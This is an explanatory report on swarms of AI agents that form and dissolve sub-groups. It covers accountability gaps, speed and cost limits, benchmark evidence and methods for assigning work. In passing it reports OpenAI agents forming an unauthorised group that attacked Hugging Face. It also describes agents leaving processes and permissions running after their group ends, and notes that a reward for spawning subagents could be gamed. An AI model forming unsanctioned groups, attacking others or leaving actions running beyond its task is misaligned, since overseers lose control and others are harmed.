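# Swarms of AI agents that form and dissolve sub-groups: coordination, accountability and failure

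## Agents, swarms and temporary sub-groups

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then either writes text or calls a tool, for instance to search the web, edit a file or run a program. The result goes into the record and the loop starts again. Tools let an agent act as well as write, so it can damage a database or send out a wrong invoice by mistake. By 2026 several companies offered software that runs many agents on one job at the same time, splits them into groups for parts of it, and disbands each group when its part ends.

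Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent products, describes the existing definitions as "nebulous" and cautions that it uses verbs such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without implying intentions or consciousness. The same caution applies when writers say that agents in a swarm promise, claim or approve.

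Software can run many copies of the same model at once. Each copy, called an instance, has its own instructions and its own context window (the text the model can take in at one time). One instance therefore has no access to another's work unless information passes between them. A swarm is a large set of agents that work at the same time and can affect one another's work by sending messages or editing the same files. A sub-group, or sub-swarm, is a set of agents within the swarm that work together temporarily on one part of the job.

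Many swarms have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the job and assigns the parts to other agents. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models direct other agents, defines an agent swarm as a hierarchy in which one orchestrator plans the task, creates subagents while the work is going on, runs them in parallel and combines their results. This definition would exclude agents that organise themselves without an orchestrator. Anyone who has to supervise agents needs a wider definition that includes such groups, because they do occur and are harder to see.

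### The scale of current use

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, launched a feature called Agent Swarm in January 2026 that could use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps. In April, the company's *Kimi K2.6* announced new limits of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 "coordinated steps". The feature has since moved to a newer model, Kimi K3, and the company's help page, *Agent Swarm*, still gives a limit of 300 sub-agents. One of the company's demonstrations used all 300 to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. All these figures come from Moonshot AI itself. It is also unclear what counts as a step, since the help page counts "tool calls" in one place and "parallel workflow steps" in another.

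Most groups are probably much smaller. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, has an experimental feature for teams of agents. The guide to that feature, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, recommends starting with three to five members for most work.

Anthropic's totals are larger. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters, September 2026) reports the company's statement that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. The 30,000 figure counts all agents running at the same time, so it is not the size of a single swarm, and it doesn't show how many of them worked together or could affect one another. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across the company, interactive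 agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked by August. It also found that reading all of their agents' output would take even non-technical employees half the working week, and that employees had turned to building tools to watch the agents instead. A group that forms and dissolves within an afternoon can easily finish before anyone has read its output.

### The life of a sub-group

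A sub-group forms, acts, hands over its work and disbands.

Forming a sub-group means choosing its members and giving each of them instructions, tools and permissions. In the scheme of Gao and colleagues, the orchestrator defines each agent it creates as φ = (r, m, τ, c), where r is a role description, m is the model that will run the agent, τ is the set of tools it may use, and c is its local context, which is the prompt for its share of the task. They write H_t for the set of subagents running at time t, and call the size of that set the system's parallelism. Because membership can change over time, anyone supervising a swarm has to specify a time when asking which agents were in it.

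The members then act, usually in parallel. They coordinate through shared state, meaning files, messages or databases that several agents can read or change. Claude Code uses a task list and a set of mailboxes, one file per agent. Members can pick up the next free task from the list, and the software locks the list's file so that two members cannot claim the same task. Each agent's run also produces a transcript, which records its inputs, its actions and, where the operator keeps it, its written reasoning. (The operator is whoever runs the agents and sets their task; the developer is whoever trained the model.) Each transcript covers only one agent, so to learn what a group did, somebody has to compare its members' transcripts with each other and with the shared state.

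In a handover, the group transfers its task, with notes and permissions, to the orchestrator, another group or a person. Much of the group's information is lost at this point, often by design. Each sub-agent in Moonshot's system keeps its own "notebook" and reports only key conclusions to the orchestrator. Bhabra's *The swarm that designs itself* describes an open-source version of the same idea that goes further, built by Doubleword, a company that rents out computing for AI models. Each task gets a new agent, which works for a few rounds and submits its results. The software then passes the results and a status line to the orchestrator and discards the agent and everything else it gathered. This keeps the orchestrator's context small and costs low, but a later reader may have a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

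Disbanding a sub-group takes time. In a Claude Code team, the main session, which Anthropic calls the lead, sends a member a shutdown request. The member can accept, or refuse with an explanation. A member that accepts still finishes its current request or tool call before shutting down.

### What outlives the group

A dissolved team leaves files behind, but which ones depends on the software. Claude Code keeps a configuration file for each team with every member's name and identifier, updates it as agents join, go idle or leave, and deletes it when the session ends. The task list stays on the disk. Someone who looks a day later can therefore read the tasks, but has to work out the membership from transcripts, which last only as long as the user's settings keep them. Doubleword's software does nearly the opposite, saving the team's design to a file and discarding the workers' notes.

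Permissions can outlast the agents that used them. The right to write to a database is stored in the database, which cannot detect that a group has closed. Anyone with the password can therefore keep using that right until someone withdraws it or it expires. Members may also start with wider permissions than they need. In a Claude Code team, members nearly always start with the same permission mode as the lead, and the user can narrow it for an individual member only after that member has started.

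Running processes are easier to overlook, because a program can keep running after the agent that started it has stopped. Anthropic tells users of its split-screen mode to check for terminal sessions that remain open after the team's session has ended, and to close them by hand.

Promises between agents leave the least record. One agent may tell another that it will retry a failed step or leave a file unchanged until noon, and the other may still be relying on that when the first agent's group disbands. Anthropic lists two related problems among the known limitations of its agent teams. After a user resumes an old session, the lead agent may send messages to members that no longer exist. Members also sometimes finish a task without marking it complete, which blocks every task that depends on it.

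### Fixed teams, orchestrated groups and groups that agents form themselves

In a fixed team, a person decides the roles and lines of communication before the work starts. For example, two agents debate and a judge picks the winner, or a writer passes drafts to a checker. Gao and colleagues observe that such systems are relatively easy to control and analyse but adapt poorly to new kinds of task. Fixed teams also make accountability easier, because the design document lists their members.

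An orchestrator, by contrast, creates groups during a run. In the research system in *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), the orchestrator is a main agent that keeps the overall state of the inquiry and can use tools itself. Whenever it judges that the work can be divided, it writes a batch of briefs, and the system starts one subagent for each in parallel. A batch may hold two briefs or twenty, and the main agent can send several batches in one run. No person chose those groups, but the main agent's transcript should show each one being created, if somebody kept it.

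Agents can form groups without a designer or an orchestrator if they have a way to contact one another. One agent asks for help, others answer, and their discussion begins to shape the work. A group is authorised if the people who run the swarm set it up or allowed it. Any other group is unauthorised, like the one among the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Real products blur these distinctions. In a Claude Code team, only the lead can add members, which is orchestration, but the members message one another directly and choose their own next tasks. Anthropic warns that when the feature is switched on, teams can also form without the user requesting one, because any subagent that Claude names starts as a team member and the software does not ask for confirmation. The user allowed this by changing a setting, but few people would recognise that as a decision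 to set up a group.

### An invented example: the missing billing records

In an invented example, a company is moving its billing records from an old database to a new one, and an engineer gives the job to an orchestrator. The orchestrator starts twelve agents, all instances of one model, and arranges them in three temporary groups. The four members of the mapping group work out which field in the old database corresponds to which field in the new one and record this in a shared file. The five members of the conversion group use that file to copy the records across in batches. The four members of the approval group compare samples from the two databases and sign off the result. One agent belongs to both the mapping group and the approval group, so the group sizes add up to thirteen.

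Each group disbands when its part ends, and by evening the orchestrator has reported success. Two days later an accountant finds that 4,000 records are missing. The mapping file, a log of the batches and a one-line approval remain. The conversion group's database account still works, and a nightly job that one of its members set up to remove duplicate records is still running. Another member had promised the approval group that it would retry a failed batch, but the log doesn't show whether it did.

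### Why changing membership blurs responsibility

If a standing team of clerks had moved the records, the company's manager would call them in and ask about it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes the assumption behind that response as common to every system of accountability, from Roman tort law to the EU AI Act. The assumption is that for each serious outcome, at least one identifiable agent (which may be a person) was involved enough and knew enough to bear responsibility. The paper also offers a proof that this assumption must fail once AI agents pass a certain threshold of autonomy. The proof applies to a formal model, and it is unclear how well that model fits a billing department. The assumption is still a good checklist, and temporary groups make each item on it harder to satisfy.

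The first problem is identifying who acted, because the group responsible may no longer exist. For example, a group that approved a migration may be gone two days later. Starting the same model with the same instructions creates a new instance with no record of the work. However, Claude Code can restore some stopped members with their saved conversations when the lead messages them, but only within the same session.

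When sub-groups share members, it is harder to tell how each group was involved in a failure. The agent that belonged to both the mapping and approval groups may have written a faulty rule and later approved it. Its transcript is one continuous run, so a reader may struggle to tell which group it was acting for at a given step. Blaming both groups then partly means blaming the same agent twice, and the approval was less independent than the plan suggested.

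Copies of one model cause a different difficulty. The five conversion agents had the same model and much the same instructions, so any of them might have made the mistake. Names in a log do not always identify the agent responsible, because one name can stand for many agents. In Doubleword's system, the orchestrator writes a persona once, such as a specialist in unsafe file access, and every task for that persona starts a new agent. When all the copies go wrong in the same way, the cause more likely lies in their shared model or instructions than in any one instance.

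Agents with different owners add to the confusion. Moonshot is trying out Claw Groups, in which users bring agents from any device, running any model, and a coordinator reassigns a task when an agent stalls. The company looks forward to the boundaries between "my agent," "your agent," and "our team" dissolving. But anyone trying to find out which agent dropped 4,000 records, and who owned it, would first have to establish those boundaries.

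*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) acknowledges that no single agent may be fully responsible for a collective outcome. It cites company law as a precedent, because the law holds a firm liable as one legal entity without having to identify an employee. The comparison partly fits the billing case, since the company that ran the migration still exists and its customers know whom to complain to. But a temporary sub-group lacks a firm's name, address and mandatory records, and has only what somebody arranged to save. The paper therefore asks for a reliable way to identify all the agents behind each harmful set of actions.

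*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives less reason to expect a single culprit. It warns that when many agents are bound by promises to one another, the chain of responsibility may have no unique end. A compromise based on a reasonable reading of what several agents were meant to do is more likely. The paper proposes to "freeze" the promises in enough detail that an investigator can still trace a behaviour to its place. In the billing case, that would have meant saving a dated list of each group's members and what each had agreed to do, including the retry of the failed batch, before the group closed.

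## Deciding whether to divide the work among groups

The company in the billing example put twelve agents on its migration. One agent might have done the job more slowly and left a single transcript to read. Dividing work can save time and, on some tasks, produce better results. It usually uses more tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies measure and charge for text) and leaves a more complicated record.

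### The limit on speed

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl published an argument about how much faster a computer can become by adding processors. Some fraction p of a job can run in parallel, and the rest, 1 − p, has to happen in order. If s workers share the parallel part equally, the job speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job would take one agent ten hours, and 80% of the work can run in parallel. The other two hours of work must be done serially. Eight agents finish the parallel part in one hour, so the job takes three hours and runs 3.3 times as fast. Twelve agents finish the parallel part in 40 minutes, so the four extra agents save only 20 minutes and the job runs 3.75 times as fast. However many agents join, the job takes at least two hours, so it can never run more than 5 times as fast.

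The law gives an upper limit on the speedup because it assumes that coordination takes no time. It also shows where the billing company could have saved time. Conversion had to wait for the mapping file, and approval had to wait for conversion, so splitting the job into three groups saved no time in itself. Any time saved came from dividing the batches among the five agents in the conversion group.

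Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether teams of agents stay within the speed-up limit set by Amdahl's law. Their teams had one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Each team was asked to write twenty small functions, with tests supplied, for a mathematics library, a sales analysis or a graphics program. In the parallel version, 18 of the 20 functions were independent. In the mixed version, ten functions formed a chain in which each depended on the one before, and in the serial version the chain had sixteen. The law limits five agents to a speed-up of about 3.6 times on the parallel version, 1.7 on the mixed one and 1.2 on the serial one.

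In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions before the run and gave each chain to a single agent. As the law predicts, teams gained most on parallel jobs and almost nothing on serial ones. Even on parallel jobs they fell short of the limit, mainly because of the GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams.

### The cost of talking

If every agent in a group can message every other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 connections, so twelve agents have 66. If the twelve are split into three groups of four, with one link between each pair of groups, they have 21 connections, 18 within the groups and three between them. If all messages went through a separate orchestrator, the twelve agents would need only twelve connections.

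With fewer connections, agents write and read fewer messages, which saves tokens and leaves more room in their context windows. But when two groups share only one link, a correction that the linked agent leaves out of its message never reaches the other group.

In their second experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents claim functions while messaging one another. The median speed-up across all runs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so these teams typically took longer than one agent working alone. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. The agents sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. In one run with Gemini agents, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and some only congratulated a teammate on its progress.

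Letting agents claim their own work did have one advantage. When one agent was slow, others could take over unfinished functions, so the median wait for the slowest member fell from 2.64 to 1.42 seconds per round.

Adding agents also increased token use. On serial jobs, teams with preassigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and were 1.13 times as fast. Among teams that chose their own work, larger teams used more tokens but were no faster.

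The comparison did not test an orchestrator that could use tokens or make a bad plan, because an ordinary program assigned the work to the teams the paper calls "centralized". Agents reported their own completion, and the system did not check that the final tests passed. The researchers reran attempts that hit the time limit, and all 91 reruns involved teams that chose their own work, so the published figures probably make those teams look better than they were.

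### Which tasks gain and which lose

A faster team may still give worse answers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) measured success rates instead of speed across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers gave teams and single agents the same tools and prompts and matched the maximum number of steps, so that a team could not score higher simply by doing more work.

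They compared a single agent with four team structures. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs. In a centralised team, they report to an orchestrator, and in a decentralised one they debate and reach a consensus. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between members. The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the benchmarks and the relative change for three team structures. For example, +80.8% means success on the finance tasks rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

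| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

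Averaged over all benchmarks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but that average combines large gains and large losses. In the finance tasks, one agent could study news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks couldn't be usefully divided this way. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

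Centralised and decentralised teams succeeded on 46.3% and 47.7% of tasks, about the same as a single agent (46.6%). The orchestrator in centralised teams helped most when separate findings had to be combined, while direct discussion in decentralised teams did better on web research and office tasks. Both structures needed nearly four times as many turns as a single agent (27.7 and 26.1 against 7.2), so with a fixed budget, each turn had fewer tokens for reasoning. Hybrid teams needed 44.3 turns and did no better.

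Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These are estimates of how far mistakes spread through the agents' transcripts; the teams' final failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The lower error growth in centralised teams still favours checking the parts before combining them.

### The 45% rule

That study's most quoted result is a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The reasoning is that a strong agent leaves little room for improvement while coordination overhead stays the same.

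The evidence for this figure is weak. It comes from dividing two coefficients in a statistical model, and the one for the number of agents was indistinguishable from zero. The other was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 new combinations of model and benchmark, but that test counted only the best of the four team structures in each case. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where single agents averaged 34.4%, centralised teams still did 19.2% worse.

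Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* Simulated customers contacted an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and either one agent or a team of three answered. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. Over about 7,950 conversations, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the rule clearly predicted a gain, the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. With its token limit removed, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

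This is strong evidence against that particular team, but the team had a serious design fault, and a better team might have lost by less. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi's fix raised this to 72% in a small trial, but they did not rerun the full experiment.

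### Comparisons at equal cost

Many results that favour teams compare a team with one attempt by one agent. The team uses several times as much computing, and a single agent also improves if it makes several attempts and takes the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked nine studies for this problem. Teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the single agent made repeated attempts. In data from one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated reached 71.5%, and a vote among five separate answers reached 74.7%.

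Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if the agents' private material, taken together, contains no information about the correct answer beyond what is in the material they all share, exchanging messages cannot add any. Discussion may still help because it makes the models compute for longer, but a single agent could use the extra computing too. So the case for a team is stronger when its members read different documents than when they all reread the same one.

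Other studies that account for computing use mostly agree. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that one agent matched or beat teams on questions that need several linked steps when both had the same number of tokens for reasoning. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long context. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) found that a team with a planner, an executor and a checker only matched a single agent, despite using two to three times the computing.

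*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports contrary evidence, with a best accuracy of 68.7% for repeated attempts by one agent, 70.0% for debate among four agents and 71.4% for a system in which five models build on each other's answers. All three methods were given a similar range of computing power. The gains are small, but they show that the result can depend on the task and on how the agents exchange answers.

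Better models may reduce the need for teams. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that adding a planner gave weaker models a modest benefit, while a single agent remained competitive and cost less. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' experiments were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models released since then can do more alone, so some tasks that benefited from a team in 2025 may no longer need one.

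### Team size and self-organisation

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) gives the best case for letting agents organise themselves. Dochkina tested teams of 4 to 256 agents on invented business tasks and had another AI model score the results. In the best arrangement, the agents worked in a fixed order, saw everything earlier agents had finished, and chose their own roles or sat out. With sixteen agents, this arrangement scored 0.875, against 0.767 for a team whose coordinator assigned the roles. In a smaller test, it scored 0.724, against 0.503 for agents that all chose roles at once. But with a weaker model, fixed roles did better than free choice.

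This is consistent with the results for self-organising programming teams, which were slow. In both studies, agents did badly when they chose work simultaneously, because several could pick the same part. Taking turns avoids the duplication but gives up the speedup possible under Amdahl's law. Dochkina's smallest team had four agents, so her results do not show whether any of these teams beat a single agent.

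Self-organising teams can also perform worse than their strongest member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that this happened even after teams learned which agent was strongest, with performance losses of up to 41.1% on machine-learning benchmarks. The agents tended to seek consensus, which also made the teams more resistant to a hostile member.

The evidence on size favours small groups. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents on one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer in decentralised teams. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, though total use kept rising. Dochkina found no significant gain in quality between 64 and 256 agents, and at 256 about 45% of them did not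 take part. Given these results, Anthropic's advice to start with three to five members seems sensible.

### Four questions before dividing a job

1. Can the parts be separated? List which steps need the results of others, estimate the parallel share and put it into Amdahl's formula. If most steps form a chain, use one agent. If several agents would have to edit the same file, they will also need rules about who owns it.

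2. Can each part be checked? Agents working on different parts do not back one another up, as *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out, so every part has to succeed. If each of twelve parts has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, all twelve are right only 54% of the time. Good checks change this. In *WybeCoder* (2026), where the task was to write verified program code, giving one team that split the work into subgoals a larger budget was better than running a second copy of it, up to about 1,200 model calls. For agents working in sequence, that point came at about 22.

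3. Can an error be undone? Groups can safely draft, search and work on copies. Changes to live records, payments and messages to customers need a single named agent or a person to approve them. An extra agent is a poor substitute for a way to reverse the change: the policy adviser in Yang and Shi's team did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database.

4. What does a second agent cost? Try one agent on a sample of the work, then several attempts by that agent, and then a team with the same token budget. Count the orchestrator's tokens and the time people will spend reading transcripts. The choice of models matters as well. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) found that teams mixing models could match the best single-model team at between 1.4 and 12 times lower cost, while giving the same two models each other's roles could cut accuracy by 36%.

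The billing job passes the first three tests in part. The batches are separate, a program can count the records in each, and the company can delete a bad copy as long as it keeps the old database. That would justify trying several agents for the conversion. The mapping file is a single set of connected rules, so one agent could probably have written it while somebody else checked it.

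## Forming a sub-group: who joins and who decides

Once the billing company has decided to use several agents for the conversion, an orchestrator can assign them, or agents can bid for the work. An agent already on the job can pass it to another, or idle agents can pick tasks from a shared list. The selection method affects how well the group suits its task and how much a person can later find out about who joined and why.

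### Assignment by an orchestrator

An orchestrator assigns work through tool calls. Bhabra describes the two that the Kimi models use. The create_subagent call sets up a role, and assign_task gives a job to an agent in that role. The model chooses the roles and tasks, while the software around it controls which tools each role may use.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 specifically to do this. Of the industrial systems covered by the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), K2.5 is the only one whose developer has disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that lead to good results. According to Moonshot AI's announcement of the model, *Kimi K2.5*, the subagents stay frozen while the orchestrator learns.

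InfoQ (2026), a software news site, lists three problems that this design addresses. Training can be unstable, and when a group succeeds it is hard to tell which member deserves the credit. An orchestrator can also fall into "serial collapse", where it runs only one agent. To prevent that, the training rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents as well as for successful work.

A reward for creating subagents could also teach a model to create useless ones. Moonshot therefore counts "critical steps", the steps a run must take one after another. If five subagents work in parallel and each takes 20 steps, the run takes 100 steps in total but only 20 critical ones. Adding a sixth subagent that does nothing useful doesn't lower the critical count, so the model gets no credit for speed by adding it.

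The training tasks also favoured dividing the work. The *Kimi K2.5* technical report (2026) describes searching many independent sources, working through long documents and downloading in large batches, tasks that one agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel.

Moonshot highlights its swarm's score of 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, against 60.6% for a single agent. However, the technical report also gives 74.9% for a single agent that clears its old context, which would leave the swarm a lead of only 3.5 points. Gao and colleagues found that K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than any other orchestrator they tested, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

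Assignment suits jobs where one agent can see the whole task and divide it sensibly. It also leaves the simplest record, because the orchestrator's transcript contains every role and task it created. That transcript may not show what each agent was able to do, since the surrounding software grants the tools, so an operator should save the software's settings with it. The main weakness of assignment is that one bad plan affects every group.

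### Bidding for tasks

Bidding is much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how networked computers, which it calls nodes, can divide up work without central control.

A node with a task becomes its manager and announces it to the others. The announcement briefly describes the task and lists the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Idle nodes that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager compares the bids and awards a contract to one or more bidders. A contractor reports its results when it finishes, and the manager can end a contract early with a termination message. A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too.

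Smith simulated a network that tracked road traffic. Some nodes had sensors and others had the computing power to interpret the signals. Each sensor node bid to the nearest manager, because communication was more reliable over shorter distances. Managers chose bidders that covered their area with a good mix of sensors. Neither side needed to know how the other made its choice.

Bidding works well when agents differ in ability or workload. If a contractor fails, its manager can announce the task again. If nobody bids, the manager can ask every node to say immediately whether it is busy, ineligible or more interested in other work. The manager can then use the replies to decide whether to wait, loosen the conditions or do the task itself.

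Bidding probably helps less when all the agents are copies of one model. Smith's bids listed sensors, which were facts about the equipment. A language model's bid would be largely a claim about its own skill, and copies would tend to make the same claim. Their bids could still usefully differ in what each agent has read, its permissions and how busy it is.

The messages make a good record because they show who bid and lost as well as who won. But Smith chose not to register contracts centrally, to save messages, so each node keeps only its own part of the record. In a swarm whose groups dissolve, the software should copy every announcement, bid and award to a log outside the group.

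### Passing the conversation to a peer

An agent that takes a customer's request may find that a specialist should handle it. OpenAI's developer guide *Handoffs* describes software that presents each possible recipient to the model as a tool. An agent that can pass requests to a refund agent, for example, has a tool called transfer_to_refund_agent.

Docker's *Handoff Tool* describes a feature of the company's agent software that lets one agent hand a conversation to another, which then answers the user directly. A separate tool delegates part of the work and returns the result. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends delegating in this way when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer.

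Handing over the conversation removes a step at which instructions can get lost. In Yang and Shi's customer-service team, the orchestrator relayed instructions to a database agent that often failed to carry them out as written. However, the sender chooses the next agent from a list of short descriptions and may choose badly, and after a few transfers there may be no agent with an overview of the case.

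Docker's agents can hand work over only to agents declared in the same configuration file, so a person has already approved every possible member. The file and the named tool calls make a clear record, but a reader has to follow the transfers through several transcripts to see which agents took part. OpenAI's software also lets developers filter what the recipient receives. The record should include the filter, because otherwise a reader may assume that the recipient was given information that the filter removed.

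### Choosing tasks from a shared board

Agents can also choose their own work from a shared list, as members of a Claude Code team do. Smith's protocol has an early version of this. When most nodes are busy, task announcements attract few bids, so an idle node can instead broadcast its abilities and the kind of task it is looking for. A manager with a suitable task then awards it to that node directly.

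A task board keeps agents occupied without an orchestrator and lets other agents take over from a slow one, but it brings the extra discussion and duplicated work seen in the self-organising teams of Mieczkowski and colleagues. Unattractive tasks can also stay on the board indefinitely. In Smith's network, each task has a manager that can notice this, and a board should likewise have somebody responsible for leftover tasks.

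The board shows who claimed each task, but not who considered it and moved on. If a new claim overwrites the old one, the record of the earlier holder is lost, so the software should log each claim and release on a new line. Agents can also gather around a task in this way without permission, as the OpenAI agents did in July 2026.

### Which groups will last

When agents can choose their groups, a group may break up as soon as one member finds a better one. Economists study this as a coalition formation game. In one version, called a hedonic game, each agent ranks the groups it could join based only on who else is in them. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies this theory to language models. A model's preference is the answer it gives when software asks it to choose between two groups.

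The theory starts with a partition, which puts every agent in exactly one group. Twelve agents can be partitioned in 4,213,597 ways, from twelve groups of one to a single group of twelve. A partition cannot include overlapping groups, such as the mapping and approval groups in the billing example.

There are three common tests of whether a partition will last:

- A partition is Nash stable if no agent would rather move to another existing group or work alone.
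- It is individually stable if any move that an agent would like to make would leave a member of the group it joins worse off. Here members can refuse entry.
- It is in the core if no set of agents could form a new group in which every one of them does better.

Suppose three agents, P, Q and R, earn points for what their group produces and share them equally. An agent working alone earns 2 points. P and Q together earn 7, P and R earn 6, Q and R earn 5, and all three together earn 8. The three agents can be divided into groups in five ways.

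| Groups | P's share | Q's share | R's share | Total | A move that would benefit the mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R apart | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | P joins Q |
| PQ, with R apart | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 9 | R joins PQ |
| PR, with Q apart | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Q joins PR |
| QR, with P apart | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7 | P joins QR |
| PQR | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 8 | None |

The three agents earn the most in total, 9 points, when P and Q form a group and R works alone. If any agent may join any group, this arrangement doesn't last, because R raises its own share from 2 points to 2.67 by joining P and Q, even though the total falls to 8. Only the group of all three is Nash stable, meaning that no agent gains by moving on its own.

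If members may refuse entry, P and Q will turn R away, because admitting R would cut their shares from 3.5 to 2.67 each. Neither gains by leaving the other, so PQ with R apart is individually stable. But the right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome. If the three start out together, no agent gains by leaving alone, so PQR is individually stable too. P and Q would both gain by leaving together, so PQR is not in the core. The only partition in the core is PQ with R apart.

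A shared board usually has open entry, so agents may join a group that would do better without them. In Smith's protocol, the manager can turn down a bid. An orchestrator could put P and Q together and leave R alone, but it would need to know what each possible group is worth. Three agents can form seven groups and twelve can form 4,095, so in practice it has to estimate these values.

Changing each agent's score to the amount it adds to its group can also help. R would then earn only 1 point by joining P and Q, because it raises their total from 7 to 8. R does better alone, so PQ with R apart is Nash stable even with open entry. However, P and Q would each score 5, for a total of 10, while their group earns only 7 points. The method therefore works for scoring agents but not for dividing a fixed budget.

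### The 2026 experiment

Guo and colleagues tested whether six language-model agents would settle into stable groups. Two ran GPT-4, two ran Claude 3 Opus and two ran Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each of 2,400 episodes, the agents formed groups to answer one question that could require mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. Every round, each agent compared its group with the alternatives, and one agent could move. An episode ended when no agent chose to move. If that had not happened after 30 rounds, the episode ended and was counted as unstable.

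The researchers compared six ways of choosing groups, with 400 episodes each. Their method, Coalition-of-Thought, tells an agent to list the members' abilities, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate each group's performance, consider the coordination overhead and then state a preference. In the table, consistency is how often an agent gave the same answer when asked to repeat a comparison.

| Method | Nash-stable episodes | Consistency | Accuracy of answers |
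|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| Direct question to each agent | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Greedy choice of the largest immediate share | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

More agents made agreement harder. With Coalition-of-Thought, stability fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten, and the average number of rounds rose from 7.2 to 28.3, close to the limit. Stability also fell to 41.5% when temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are, was raised from 0 to 1. Groups made up only of Claude agents were more stable than mixed ones (81.2%) but less accurate (0.74).

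If six agents each make one comparison per round, the average of 11.4 rounds takes about 68 model calls before any agent starts on the answer, which is a lot for a single question. None of the baselines was a single agent with the same amount of computing, so the experiment doesn't show that forming groups was worthwhile.

Guo and colleagues prove that a Nash-stable partition exists under certain conditions:

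- Any two groups that differ in value to an agent differ by at least a minimum gap, δ.
- Every move that benefits an agent also raises the total value of all the groups.
- Replacing a member with a more capable one never lowers a group's value.
- Agents reliably choose the better group when the difference exceeds an error margin, ε, which must be smaller than δ/2.

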